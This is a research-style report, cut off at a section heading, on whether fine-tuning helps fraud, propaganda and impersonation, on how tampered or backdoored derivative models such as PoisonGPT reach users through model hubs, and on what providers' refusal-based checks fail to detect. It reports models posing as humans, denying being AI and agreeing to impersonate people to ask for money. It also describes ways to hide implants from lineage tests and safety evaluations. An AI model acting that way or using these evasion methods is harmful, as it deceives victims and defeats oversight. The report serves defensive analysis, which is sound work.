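Fraudsters and propagandists may not need fine-tuning, because they usually write the prompts themselves and send the output to other people. Much of what they ask for also looks innocent, and models don't normally refuse to write a warm message to a stranger, an email in a colleague's tone or an argument for lower taxes. Attackers who want strangers to run insecure code or trust slanted answers do need to alter the model, because they don't control the prompt.

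Fine-tuning is worth the trouble only if it achieves something a good prompt can't, either by making the writing more convincing or by getting the model to write what it would otherwise refuse. So far, it seems to help little with persuasion and much more with imitating a particular person's writing.

### What training adds to political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this question in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group.

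They tried two kinds of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, the team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. This copy, called a reward model, never talked to participants. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect:

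$$y^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_k\}} R(h, y)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the candidate replies, and $R$ is the reward model's prediction. The table compares the gains from training with those from other changes:

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, compatible with no effect |
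| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

In the paper, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. But supervised fine-tuning, the only one of the two methods that changed the weights of the model that wrote the replies, had no clear effect. The gain came from the other method, in which a second model chose among the first one's replies. A campaign that copied this method would need to train only the second model, but it would have to generate a dozen replies for each one it sent.

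The reward model mattered most for small models. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among open models with identical chat training, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points, so the reward model had roughly the same effect as a 19-fold increase. This is the best evidence that training could help a propagandist with little money. However, a one-line instruction to use facts and evidence increased persuasion by about as much. An attacker could probably combine the two, because the reward model chose among replies to the same prompt.

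The gain was much smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their replies vary less. If the predicted effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 replies is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. When the replies are nearly alike, the standard deviation is tiny, so choosing the best one adds little. An attacker might do better by picking the right commercial model, since two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart.

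More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower in the more persuasive release of GPT-4o, and it fell from 78 to 62 percent when the team instructed that model to rely on information. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points, while imitating successful conversations raised it by 5. Lying does not seem to make a model more persuasive, though. When the team told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true.

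### Prompted models against expert persuaders

Attackers would have an obvious reason to fine-tune models for persuasion if prompted models were poor at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against strong human opponents. The researchers steered the models with prompts and describe no fine-tuning for persuasion.

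The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the model gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

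Speed and length explain most of the advantage. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The experiments used text only, between strangers, so friends or people speaking face to face might do better.

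Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a good deal to a campaign that needs votes months later, but much less to a fraudster who needs immediate payment.

The team withheld most transcripts, partly because someone could train persuasion models on transcripts annotated with each conversation's effect. This precaution is reasonable, since the earlier reward model learned from such data. But an attacker has less to gain from training when a model already outperforms world champions.

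### Arguing people into false beliefs

Safety training might hinder a propagandist who wants a model to argue for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing directly whether removing that training helps. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which fine-tuning had removed nearly all the safeguards, and the second used the ordinary GPT-4o.

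The fine-tuned version raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the ordinary one raised it by 11.9. The difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9). When instructed to argue for the conspiracy, both versions did so in 97 percent of conversations. The safeguards had not stopped the ordinary model, so removing them had little effect. The two experiments had separately recruited participants, which makes the comparison weaker than a single randomised trial, but it would probably have revealed a large advantage from fine-tuning.

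Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the conspiracy by 16 to 23 points without any fine-tuning. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. If every capable model behaved like GPT-5.2, a propagandist would have good reason to remove that resistance, but switching models is easier while others comply.

An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut GPT-4o's effect to 4.6 points. This protects people only when someone other than the attacker controls the prompt. The model also sometimes misled people by selecting true facts, which a check of individual claims would miss. When researchers corrected the false claims right after the conversation, participants believed the conspiracy less than they had at the start.

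### Imitating an author

Fine-tuning makes much more difference to style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote short passages in the style of celebrated authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

The prompted models received the same material as the human writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. For fine-tuning, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. Each copy thereby learned how its author would write a given scene.

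Readers compared a model's passage with a human's without knowing which was which. Readers with creative-writing training chose the model's passage as closer to the style of the author being imitated about 29 percent of the time when the model was only prompted, and 74 percent of the time after it was fine-tuned. Among general readers, the share rose from about 51 to 80 percent. Pangram, a tool for detecting machine-written text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

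Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to the loss of stock phrases, which had marked the prompted passages as machine-written. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from a single model imitating 30. The differences are probably too large for this to explain all of them. However, the models were compared with other imitators, so the experiment does not show that readers would mistake their work for the author's own.

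### Imitating someone the victim knows

Most people targeted by impersonators have published little. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five writing samples from each of about 400 ordinary authors and asked for new text in the same style. The models imitated style better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts, which are more informal. Their output remained easy to identify as machine-written, and extra samples helped little. This suggests that prompting has a limit, but the study didn't test fine-tuning.

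Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, did. Participants had three-minute text chats in which they were talking either to someone they knew or to a model imitating that person. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the person's own message history and gave the commercial models a short sample of the person's chat instead. All the models in the table could also look up facts from the person's past messages:

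| Who was replying | How the researchers prepared it | Chats in which participants took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 5% |
| o1 | Prompt | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompt | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on 500 examples | 25% |
| | Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| | Fine-tuning on the largest set | 44% |
| The real person | None | 71% |

A small open model with enough training thus fooled people more often than much larger prompted ones. The claim that 500 examples are enough to beat the best prompted model is weaker, since the two rates were nearly the same. The researchers report a computing cost of less than $5. They also found that every model they tested agreed to pose as someone in an invented emergency and ask for money, so an attacker would have no refusals to remove.

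Imitating a person's emails may take even less data. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, a 2025 position paper, describes a study by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which models trained on 75 of a person's emails wrote new ones. Evaluators judged more than half of the new emails to be genuine, even after being warned to be suspicious. An attacker with access to one stolen mailbox could easily collect 75 emails.

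To imitate someone convincingly, a model needs their knowledge as well as their style. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages and found that style and knowledge depend on different methods. Fine-tuning was better at everyday chat, while methods that look up old messages were better on opinions and preferences. No method reliably fooled the volunteer's acquaintances, but all did much better with strangers. A new employee who gets a message from a chief executive they have never met is much like those strangers.

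More recent work raises the possibility that prompting is catching up with fine-tuning. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of themselves without fine-tuning, by looking up relevant messages from a ten-year archive and adding them to the prompt. People who knew the author chatted with two participants at once and tried to pick out the author. When the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, people chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real author, they correctly chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. That is too few rounds to tell whether the system was indistinguishable from the author or fairly easy to spot, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent.

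Software that compares writing samples may catch imitations that people miss, though the evidence conflicts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites work by Zeng and Nini in which GPT-4o was prompted to imitate particular people and failed to fool established systems for verifying authorship. It also cites more elaborate attacks, using open models, that succeeded up to 78 percent of the time. A bank or employer could use such software only if it had genuine samples of the person's writing, and few people check their messages this way.

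### Trials of phishing and romance fraud

Phishing emails are usually measured by whether recipients click the link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found click rates of 12 percent for a control email, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that a person had checked and could edit. A fine-tuned model would therefore have to beat human experts to offer much improvement. The click rates don't show how many recipients would have gone on to enter a password or send money.

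In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends someone over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people that the team studied closely, 87 percent of the staff made first contact and built trust, working from scripts and detailed playbooks. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

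The researchers then tested whether a model could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a model. The participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the human operator, a difference of about six people. The trial covered only trust-building, so it can't show how many people would have handed over their savings.

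Gressel and colleagues' study suggests why criminals may not need to remove safeguards. It focuses on commercial chat models that customers steer with standing instructions. Commercial models posed as humans and denied being AI, even when asked to disclose it. Three popular content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. The study also reports that scam organisations already use language models widely, including for translation, which no safety training would block.

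### What criminals and propagandists actually run

Criminal forums have sold chatbots advertised as unrestricted since at least mid-2023, when WormGPT appeared. Its seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and trained it further on material about malware. Later products with the same name seem to have needed less work. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of them and traced one to xAI's Grok and the other to Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Both used instructions that told the model to drop its usual restrictions.

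The Grok product is probably an existing service with a new name and a different prompt. The seller of the Mixtral product could also have fine-tuned the model, because anyone can download its weights, but the instructions alone could explain the product's behaviour. A product's name and advertising are therefore poor evidence that a criminal group has trained a model. Buyers may be paying mainly for convenience, or for a prompt they could have written themselves.

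Influence operations provide a clearer case of altered weights. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reported in 2025 that a Russian network of fake news sites known as CopyCop was running its own "uncensored" models based on Meta's Llama 3. Such models have usually had their refusals removed by fine-tuning or abliteration. Removing refusals increases the range of requests the models will fulfill, but it would not by itself make the articles more convincing. Because the network runs the models on its own machines, no provider can read its prompts or close its account, but this would also be true if it used an unaltered open-weight model.

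Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports of covert operations using AI to hold text conversations with the public. If such operations record which conversations changed people's minds, they will be collecting the data needed to train a reward model.

### The data an attacker needs, and what would show an advantage

Training a model to persuade requires conversations with measured outcomes. Researchers have collected these by paying tens of thousands of people to state their opinions before and after a chat. A large scam operation may already have similar data, since it knows which conversations ended in a payment. Its records would be noisier than data from a controlled experiment, because the outcome depends on the victim's wealth and loneliness as well as on the messages. There appears to be no publicly known case of a scam group training a model this way.

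Impersonating someone requires samples of their writing. The studies used anything from 75 emails to an author's complete works, and none of it would look harmful to a provider screening training data. A stolen mailbox gives an attacker both the person's style and the relevant facts, including who their colleagues are and what those colleagues are waiting for. Impersonation is therefore the most likely of the three aims to benefit from fine-tuning, particularly when the messages must stay convincing over a long exchange.

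A fraudster may profit more from sending more messages than from fine-tuning a model to be more convincing. Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 messages and 1 percent of the recipients pay. If fine-tuning raises the rate to 1.2 percent, the fraudster gains 20 victims. Sending another 10,000 messages with the original model would gain 100, probably at little extra cost. Better writing is worth more when there are few possible targets, such as the finance director of one particular company.

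A fair test would give a prompted copy and a fine-tuned copy of the same open-weight model the same information about the person to be imitated, then compare them on people who don't know which copy they are talking to. Experiments so far mostly compare different models, or give the fine-tuned model far more of the person's writing. The test should also record the money and time spent per success, including time spent collecting data. Outside the laboratory, the most convincing evidence would be a seized server containing a fine-tuned model and records showing that it brought in more money than the prompted model it replaced.

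## How tampered derivative models reach users

Many people who run open-weight models download a derivative model, which someone other than the original developer has altered and republished. An attacker who wants to slant answers or plant insecure code can publish a derivative and reach strangers without breaking into their computers.

### How derivatives multiply

The largest source of these models is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Publishers make derivatives in four main ways: they fine-tune an existing model, train an adapter (a small file of extra weights that users attach to the model), merge several models by combining their weights, or make compressed copies that fit on smaller computers.

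Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on the hub and found long chains of such changes. One family began with IBM's Granite 3.1, whose direct descendants were five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and the family reached five generations. Someone who downloads a model from the last generation may be relying on four publishers besides IBM.

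*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the hub held 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026. Counts of derivatives vary by source. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 models if it included every one tagged with the Qwen name. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives.

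None of these statistics measures how often people check where a model came from. The best available figures measure how often publishers provide that information. *modelDNA* cites a finding that more than 60 percent of models on the hub have no documented parent, though some of these are presumably original models. Estimates of how many models have a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses, differ widely. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 percent of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than half have none. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with wording that suggests a program wrote them.

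Users increasingly get models from developers with no company or university behind them. By Hugging Face's count, these developers accounted for 17 percent of downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Many of them compress or adapt other people's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 to 39 percent over roughly the same period.

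Publishing a tampered model doesn't guarantee that people will download it. About half the models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for almost half of all downloads. An attacker therefore needs to use a trusted name, fake popularity, or offer something people want.

### PoisonGPT

A 2023 demonstration by the security company Mithril Security made this threat widely known. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that its output named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They published the altered model under the name "EleuterAI", imitating the group's name but omitting the "h".

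They didn't fine-tune the model. They used ROME, a method that changes a single fact by editing the weights directly. ROME stands for "rank-one model editing", and a rank-one edit to a weight matrix $W$ has this form:

$$W' = W + ab^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, the matrix's output changes by $a\,(b\cdot x)$. The editor chooses $b$ so that $b\cdot x$ is large when the model processes the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise. For example, if $b$ is $(1,0)$ and $a$ is $(0,2)$, the output for the input $(1,0)$ shifts by $(0,2)$, and the output for $(0,1)$ doesn't change. Abliteration also makes a rank-one edit to each matrix it changes, but it targets a signal that the model uses for refusals on every topic.

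On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. This suggests the edit did little damage elsewhere, but it's weak evidence that the edit was hard to find, because a false fact about the moon landing is unlikely to affect a test of toxic language. A tester who knew to ask about the moon landing would have exposed the edit with one question.

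The experiment also didn't show that strangers would fall for the false name. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the model. The model's page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it didn't mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew it had been altered. Hugging Face's spokesperson agreed that the problem was real but pointed out that Mithril had a tool to sell for proving where a model came from.

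PoisonGPT shows how an altered model could get onto a hub. It was made by editing weights directly, so it isn't evidence of what fine-tuning can implant, but a fine-tuned model could get there the same way because a file of weights carries no record of how someone produced it. Direct editing may have become less useful to attackers. When Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. Fine-tuning has worked on newer models, including the Llama-3.3 70B in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment.

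### Malware, uncensored models and altered answers

News reports and security companies often treat three different problems as one: model files that run malicious code when loaded, models openly advertised as having no refusals, and models whose answers could have been secretly altered, as PoisonGPT's were.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes two of the ordinary software features that malicious files exploit. Python's pickle format, which many publishers have used to store models, can execute commands as soon as a program opens the file. Some models also come with their own code, which runs if the user turns on a setting to trust it. Both attacks target the user's computer, and the model's answers may be normal.

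Headline counts make these files look more common than they are. Protect AI, a security company, reported in *4M Models Scanned* that by April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, nearly 4 percent of the repositories. But its scanner flags anything that can execute code, whatever the purpose. A competitor, JFrog, claims that its method eliminates 96 percent of the false positives from existing scanners on the hub. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions that can execute code. Axios reported in *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) that these models "had malicious code", but the scan had not established that.

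Some model files that behave like attacks may have been made without harmful intent. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a set of flagged models, about 20 percent of which opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else control the computer. One such model and many of the others seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

Real malware does exist, though. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four real-world samples, including a model with a reverse shell that Hugging Face removed within two days. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release. The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that installed a program to steal data from Windows computers. The page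 reached the hub's trending list with 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated the figures. The number of real victims is therefore unknown.

Uncensored models are easy to find because their publishers put words like "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the name. People do use them, as the Russian network CopyCop did. It is harder to establish how common they are, because the hub counts them together with all other derivatives, and a search by name would miss any that were labeled differently. The person who downloads one isn't deceived, but may use it to deceive others.

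There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker getting a secretly altered language model into real use. The security company Barracuda wrote in *PoisonGPT* (2025) that nobody had yet confirmed that a malicious actor had released a poisoned model. The known examples come from researchers. DeepSeek-R1 has produced insecure code, but CrowdStrike considered deliberate sabotage unlikely.

### Whether an implant passes to later models

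A hidden change would do much more harm if it survived in models that other people built from the altered one. An attacker can also get a hidden change into other people's models without access to their training. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a backdoored adapter and waits for others to merge it into their models.

Further training can remove unwanted behaviour, but a downstream developer can't count on it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then removed nearly all of the misalignment by training it on harmless chat. That misalignment was a side effect of the training, however, and a deliberate implant might last longer. When Li and colleagues combined attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning, a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against an attack from another. Whether a defence worked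 also depended on the model's architecture and existing safety training.

Merging weakens each parent's contribution. In a common method, the merged weights are

$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(W_i - B)$$

where $B$ is the shared base model, $W_i$ is the $i$-th parent and $\lambda_i$ is that parent's share. The recipe for Monarch-7B, a merge of three fine-tunes, gives shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If someone had implanted a slant in the third parent, the merged model would contain roughly 30 percent of the change in weights that produced it. It wouldn't necessarily give slanted answers 30 percent as often. The slant might disappear completely or survive almost intact, and the formula can't predict which.

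Compression usually leaves a model's weights close to their original values. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the original Mistral-7B with a copy compressed to about 4 bits per weight and found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between the two sets of weights. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. But compression can still change behaviour. It undid the topic unlock in R1 1776, so it might also remove an implant from another model, or it could bring back a behaviour that later training had suppressed. Finding out how a compressed copy behaves therefore requires testing that copy.

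### What hashes, signatures and model cards establish

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight in a model file changes its hash, so a user who has the correct hash from a trusted source can confirm that a download is identical to the original. Comparing hashes doesn't help much with derivatives, because an honest fine-tune or compressed copy also has a different hash from its parent.

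A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't show how the model behaves. Mithril could have put a valid signature on its altered GPT-J as "EleuterAI", and signing would have protected only users who required a signature matching the real EleutherAI's key.

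Tools for signing models are fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Official guidance is voluntary. NIST's secure development practices for generative AI, published in July 2024, advise organisations to verify the integrity and provenance of any model they acquire before using it. This advice is sound but difficult to follow when a publisher has documented neither the parent model nor the training data.

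Huynh and Hardouin wanted a stronger guarantee, a cryptographic proof that links a model to the data and code that produced it. They argue that repeating the training instead is impractical, because random variation in hardware and software makes it almost impossible to get the same weights twice, and large models cost too much to retrain. With such a proof, an auditor would know which data and code to examine but would still have to judge whether the data were harmful. That could be hard, since the slanted medical notes in Yang and colleagues' experiment came with plausible reasons.

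A model card is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI release copied a genuine model card. The field that names a model's parent is optional, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it.

### Tests of a model's ancestry

Lineage tests compare the weights themselves, so they don't depend on the publisher's honesty. Fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. The tool in *modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and compares samples from the same positions in both sets of weights. It also compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, along with two other statistics. It uses these comparisons to estimate the probability that one model derives from the other.

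Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 models whose makers had documented the parent. The tool identified the right parent every time, and it made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. This is a good result on a small sample. A tool that was right only 80 percent of the time would still get 13 out of 13 about once in 20 attempts. Some harder cases also show where the method struggles:

| Model | How its makers produced it | What the tool concluded |
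|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b | Light fine-tuning of Llama 2 | Right parent, but classed as a compressed copy |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | A chain of merges and fine-tunes | Right family, exact parent unresolved |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Adding layers to an existing model | No match |
| A copy compressed with GPTQ | Packing the weights into 4 bits | No verdict, though the right parent ranked first |

The first row matters most for hidden changes, because the fine-tuning changed the weights so little that the tool classified the result as the same model in another number format. An attacker who implants one narrow behaviour might also change the weights very little, and an edit confined to a small part of the model, like PoisonGPT's, would probably be even harder to detect in a sample. Even a perfect lineage test would show only that a model derives from Llama 2, which is true of harmless and sabotaged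 derivatives alike.

An attacker can also hide which model a derivative came from. Rearranging the model's weights without changing its answers defeats three of the tool's four measures. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, leaves no link between the two models' weights.

Lineage tests are more useful for catching false claims about origin. In 2024, outsiders compared weights and found that Reflection-70B was not the breakthrough fine-tune its makers had advertised. The same year, others showed that Llama3-V had largely copied another model. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that such discoveries have depended on someone with the right skills having spare time to investigate.

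### How much the lack of known cases means

Some people regard secretly altered models as a mostly hypothetical threat. Nobody has confirmed a real attack in the more than three years since PoisonGPT, and most models on the hub have so few downloads that an attacker would struggle to reach anyone. Criminals can also profit faster from malware. The people behind the fake OpenAI release had a convincing page and a place on the trending list, and they used both to steal data rather than to slant a model's answers.

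Nobody has the means to count the tampered models that reach users. Hugging Face scans files in public repositories for unsafe code, as its *Hub documentation* explains, but altered weights contain no code to find. Verma and Patel write in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that backdoored models are nearly invisible to code review, scanners that examine a file without running it, and inventories of software components. Hugging Face's spokesperson conceded in 2023 that even the best methods for examining models could miss important aspects of their behaviour.

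A simple calculation helps to weigh the two arguments. Suppose that attackers have $N$ secretly altered models in use, and that investigators have an independent chance $d$ of exposing each one. The probability that they expose none is

$$P(\text{none exposed}) = (1-d)^N$$

If $d$ is 1 percent, investigators would miss every one of ten such models about 90 percent of the time, every one of a hundred about 37 percent, and every one of three hundred about 5 percent. So the absence of known cases is real evidence against hundreds of altered models, even if exposure is rare, but it is almost no help in judging whether there are a few.

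Nobody knows the true value of $d$, and it surely varies. A model that gave every user false medical advice would probably attract attention eventually, but one that misbehaved only with a single company's employees might never do so, and its attacker wouldn't need many downloads. The claim that the threat is hypothetical is therefore more convincing for crude attacks on the general public than for careful attacks on chosen victims. States have more reason than ordinary criminals to attempt careful attacks, because they can wait longer for results and don't need the attack to make money.

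## What refusal-based checks detect and what they miss

Whether testers detect an altered model depends largely on what they look for. A refusal test works well for detecting a model that an attacker has trained to refuse nothing, but it doesn't include the ordinary questions that bring out slanted answers or insecure code.

### The checks that providers run

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can check for harm by screening the uploaded data before training, testing the finished model before release, and monitoring its output once people are using it.

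Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model when customers fine-tune OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, its guide for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes an automatic search of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the content exceeds a set severity, the training job fails. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm, which don't include fraud or hacking. Customers can't deploy a model that produces too much of any of the four, and they can't change the limits.

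OpenAI's test after training is broader. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company assesses every finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold, which the guide doesn't give. OpenAI blocks a model that misses the threshold in any category and tells the customer which categories it failed.

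None of the 13 categories covers code security or reciting copyrighted text. The category closest to political slant is "propaganda", which means praise or help for ideologies that violate OpenAI's policies, so steady hostility to a mainstream politician would probably not count. A category for advice that violates policy might catch some false medical recommendations, depending on what questions OpenAI asks.

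Customers complain that these checks also block legitimate fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one says that the company rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why. Another, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, reports that the same dataset and settings produced a model that passed and later one that failed. A reply in that thread says OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. These complaints are unverified and don't show how common such errors are.

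Monitoring can catch problems that a test before release missed, because real users ask far more questions than any tester. But a filter that checks one message at a time can flag only harm that is visible in that message, so it would miss most romance-baiting. Providers also cannot monitor an open-weight model that runs on somebody else's computer.

The number of services where these checks apply is changing, and OpenAI is closing its own. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has accepted new training jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last customers will lose the ability to train on January 6, 2027, and on January 14 OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with the versions that customers fine-tuned from them. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide carries the same closure notice. Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o for its existing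 customers in February 2026 (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Google is expanding its service, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from November 20.

In September, Google Cloud also added a preview of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to its console. Customers supply prompts and a reward function, which can be a Python program or another model that grades the answers. This makes screening harder, because the upload contains no example answers to inspect. A provider would have to work out which answers the reward function scores highly, or rely on testing the finished model.

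### What a refusal test shows for each objective

The table separates what researchers have measured from what follows from the design of the test.

| Objective | Measured | Inferred result of a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | All 21 models in *TamperBench* scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness after at least one attack | Clear failure, unless the model complies only after a secret cue |
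| One unlocked domain | No published test of a model with one dangerous domain cleanly unlocked | Failure in one category, which an average can hide |
| Added capability | gpt-oss scored 0.0 on long biology questions because it refused them, and it never refused the hacking tests | Ambiguous, because refusals can change without any change in skill, and the reverse |
| Slanted or deceptive answers | Testers who didn't know the politician's name found nothing wrong with Lamerton and Roger's loyal models | Pass, because the fault lies in answers to other questions |
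| Insecure code | After training on insecure code mixed with chat, under 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to plain general questions were misaligned | Pass, unless the training also causes broad misalignment |
| Fraud and impersonation | Every model Shi and colleagues tested agreed to pose as someone asking for money in an emergency | Little change where the original model also complies |
| Verbatim regurgitation | A GPT-4 model trained on book passages gave top-grade harmful answers to 34.4 percent of requests | Pass by design, though the training may weaken refusals by accident |

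Testing for refusal removal is straightforward because refusal-based checks measure exactly what the attacker changed. But the tester has to make harmful requests and see whether the model fulfills them, not just ask the model to judge them. Kabir and Tiganj's RLVR models still rated harmful requests as harmful while fulfilling them, so a tester who asked only for their judgement would have been wrongly reassured.

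A refusal-based check could mislead about whether fine-tuning added capabilities. If the model refuses less often, the attacker may only have made it willing to share what it already knew. If it refuses as often as before, the attacker may have done nothing, or may have added specialist knowledge and left the refusals for someone else to remove.

For the last row, a refusal test can't measure whether a model recites a novel, because a list of harmful questions contains no request to continue one. Yet the model in the table would have failed such a test badly. The provider would have learned that the fine-tuning had damaged the safety training, but not that the customer had trained the model on books. An attacker might remove even that clue by mixing examples of refusal into the training data.

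### How an average hides one category

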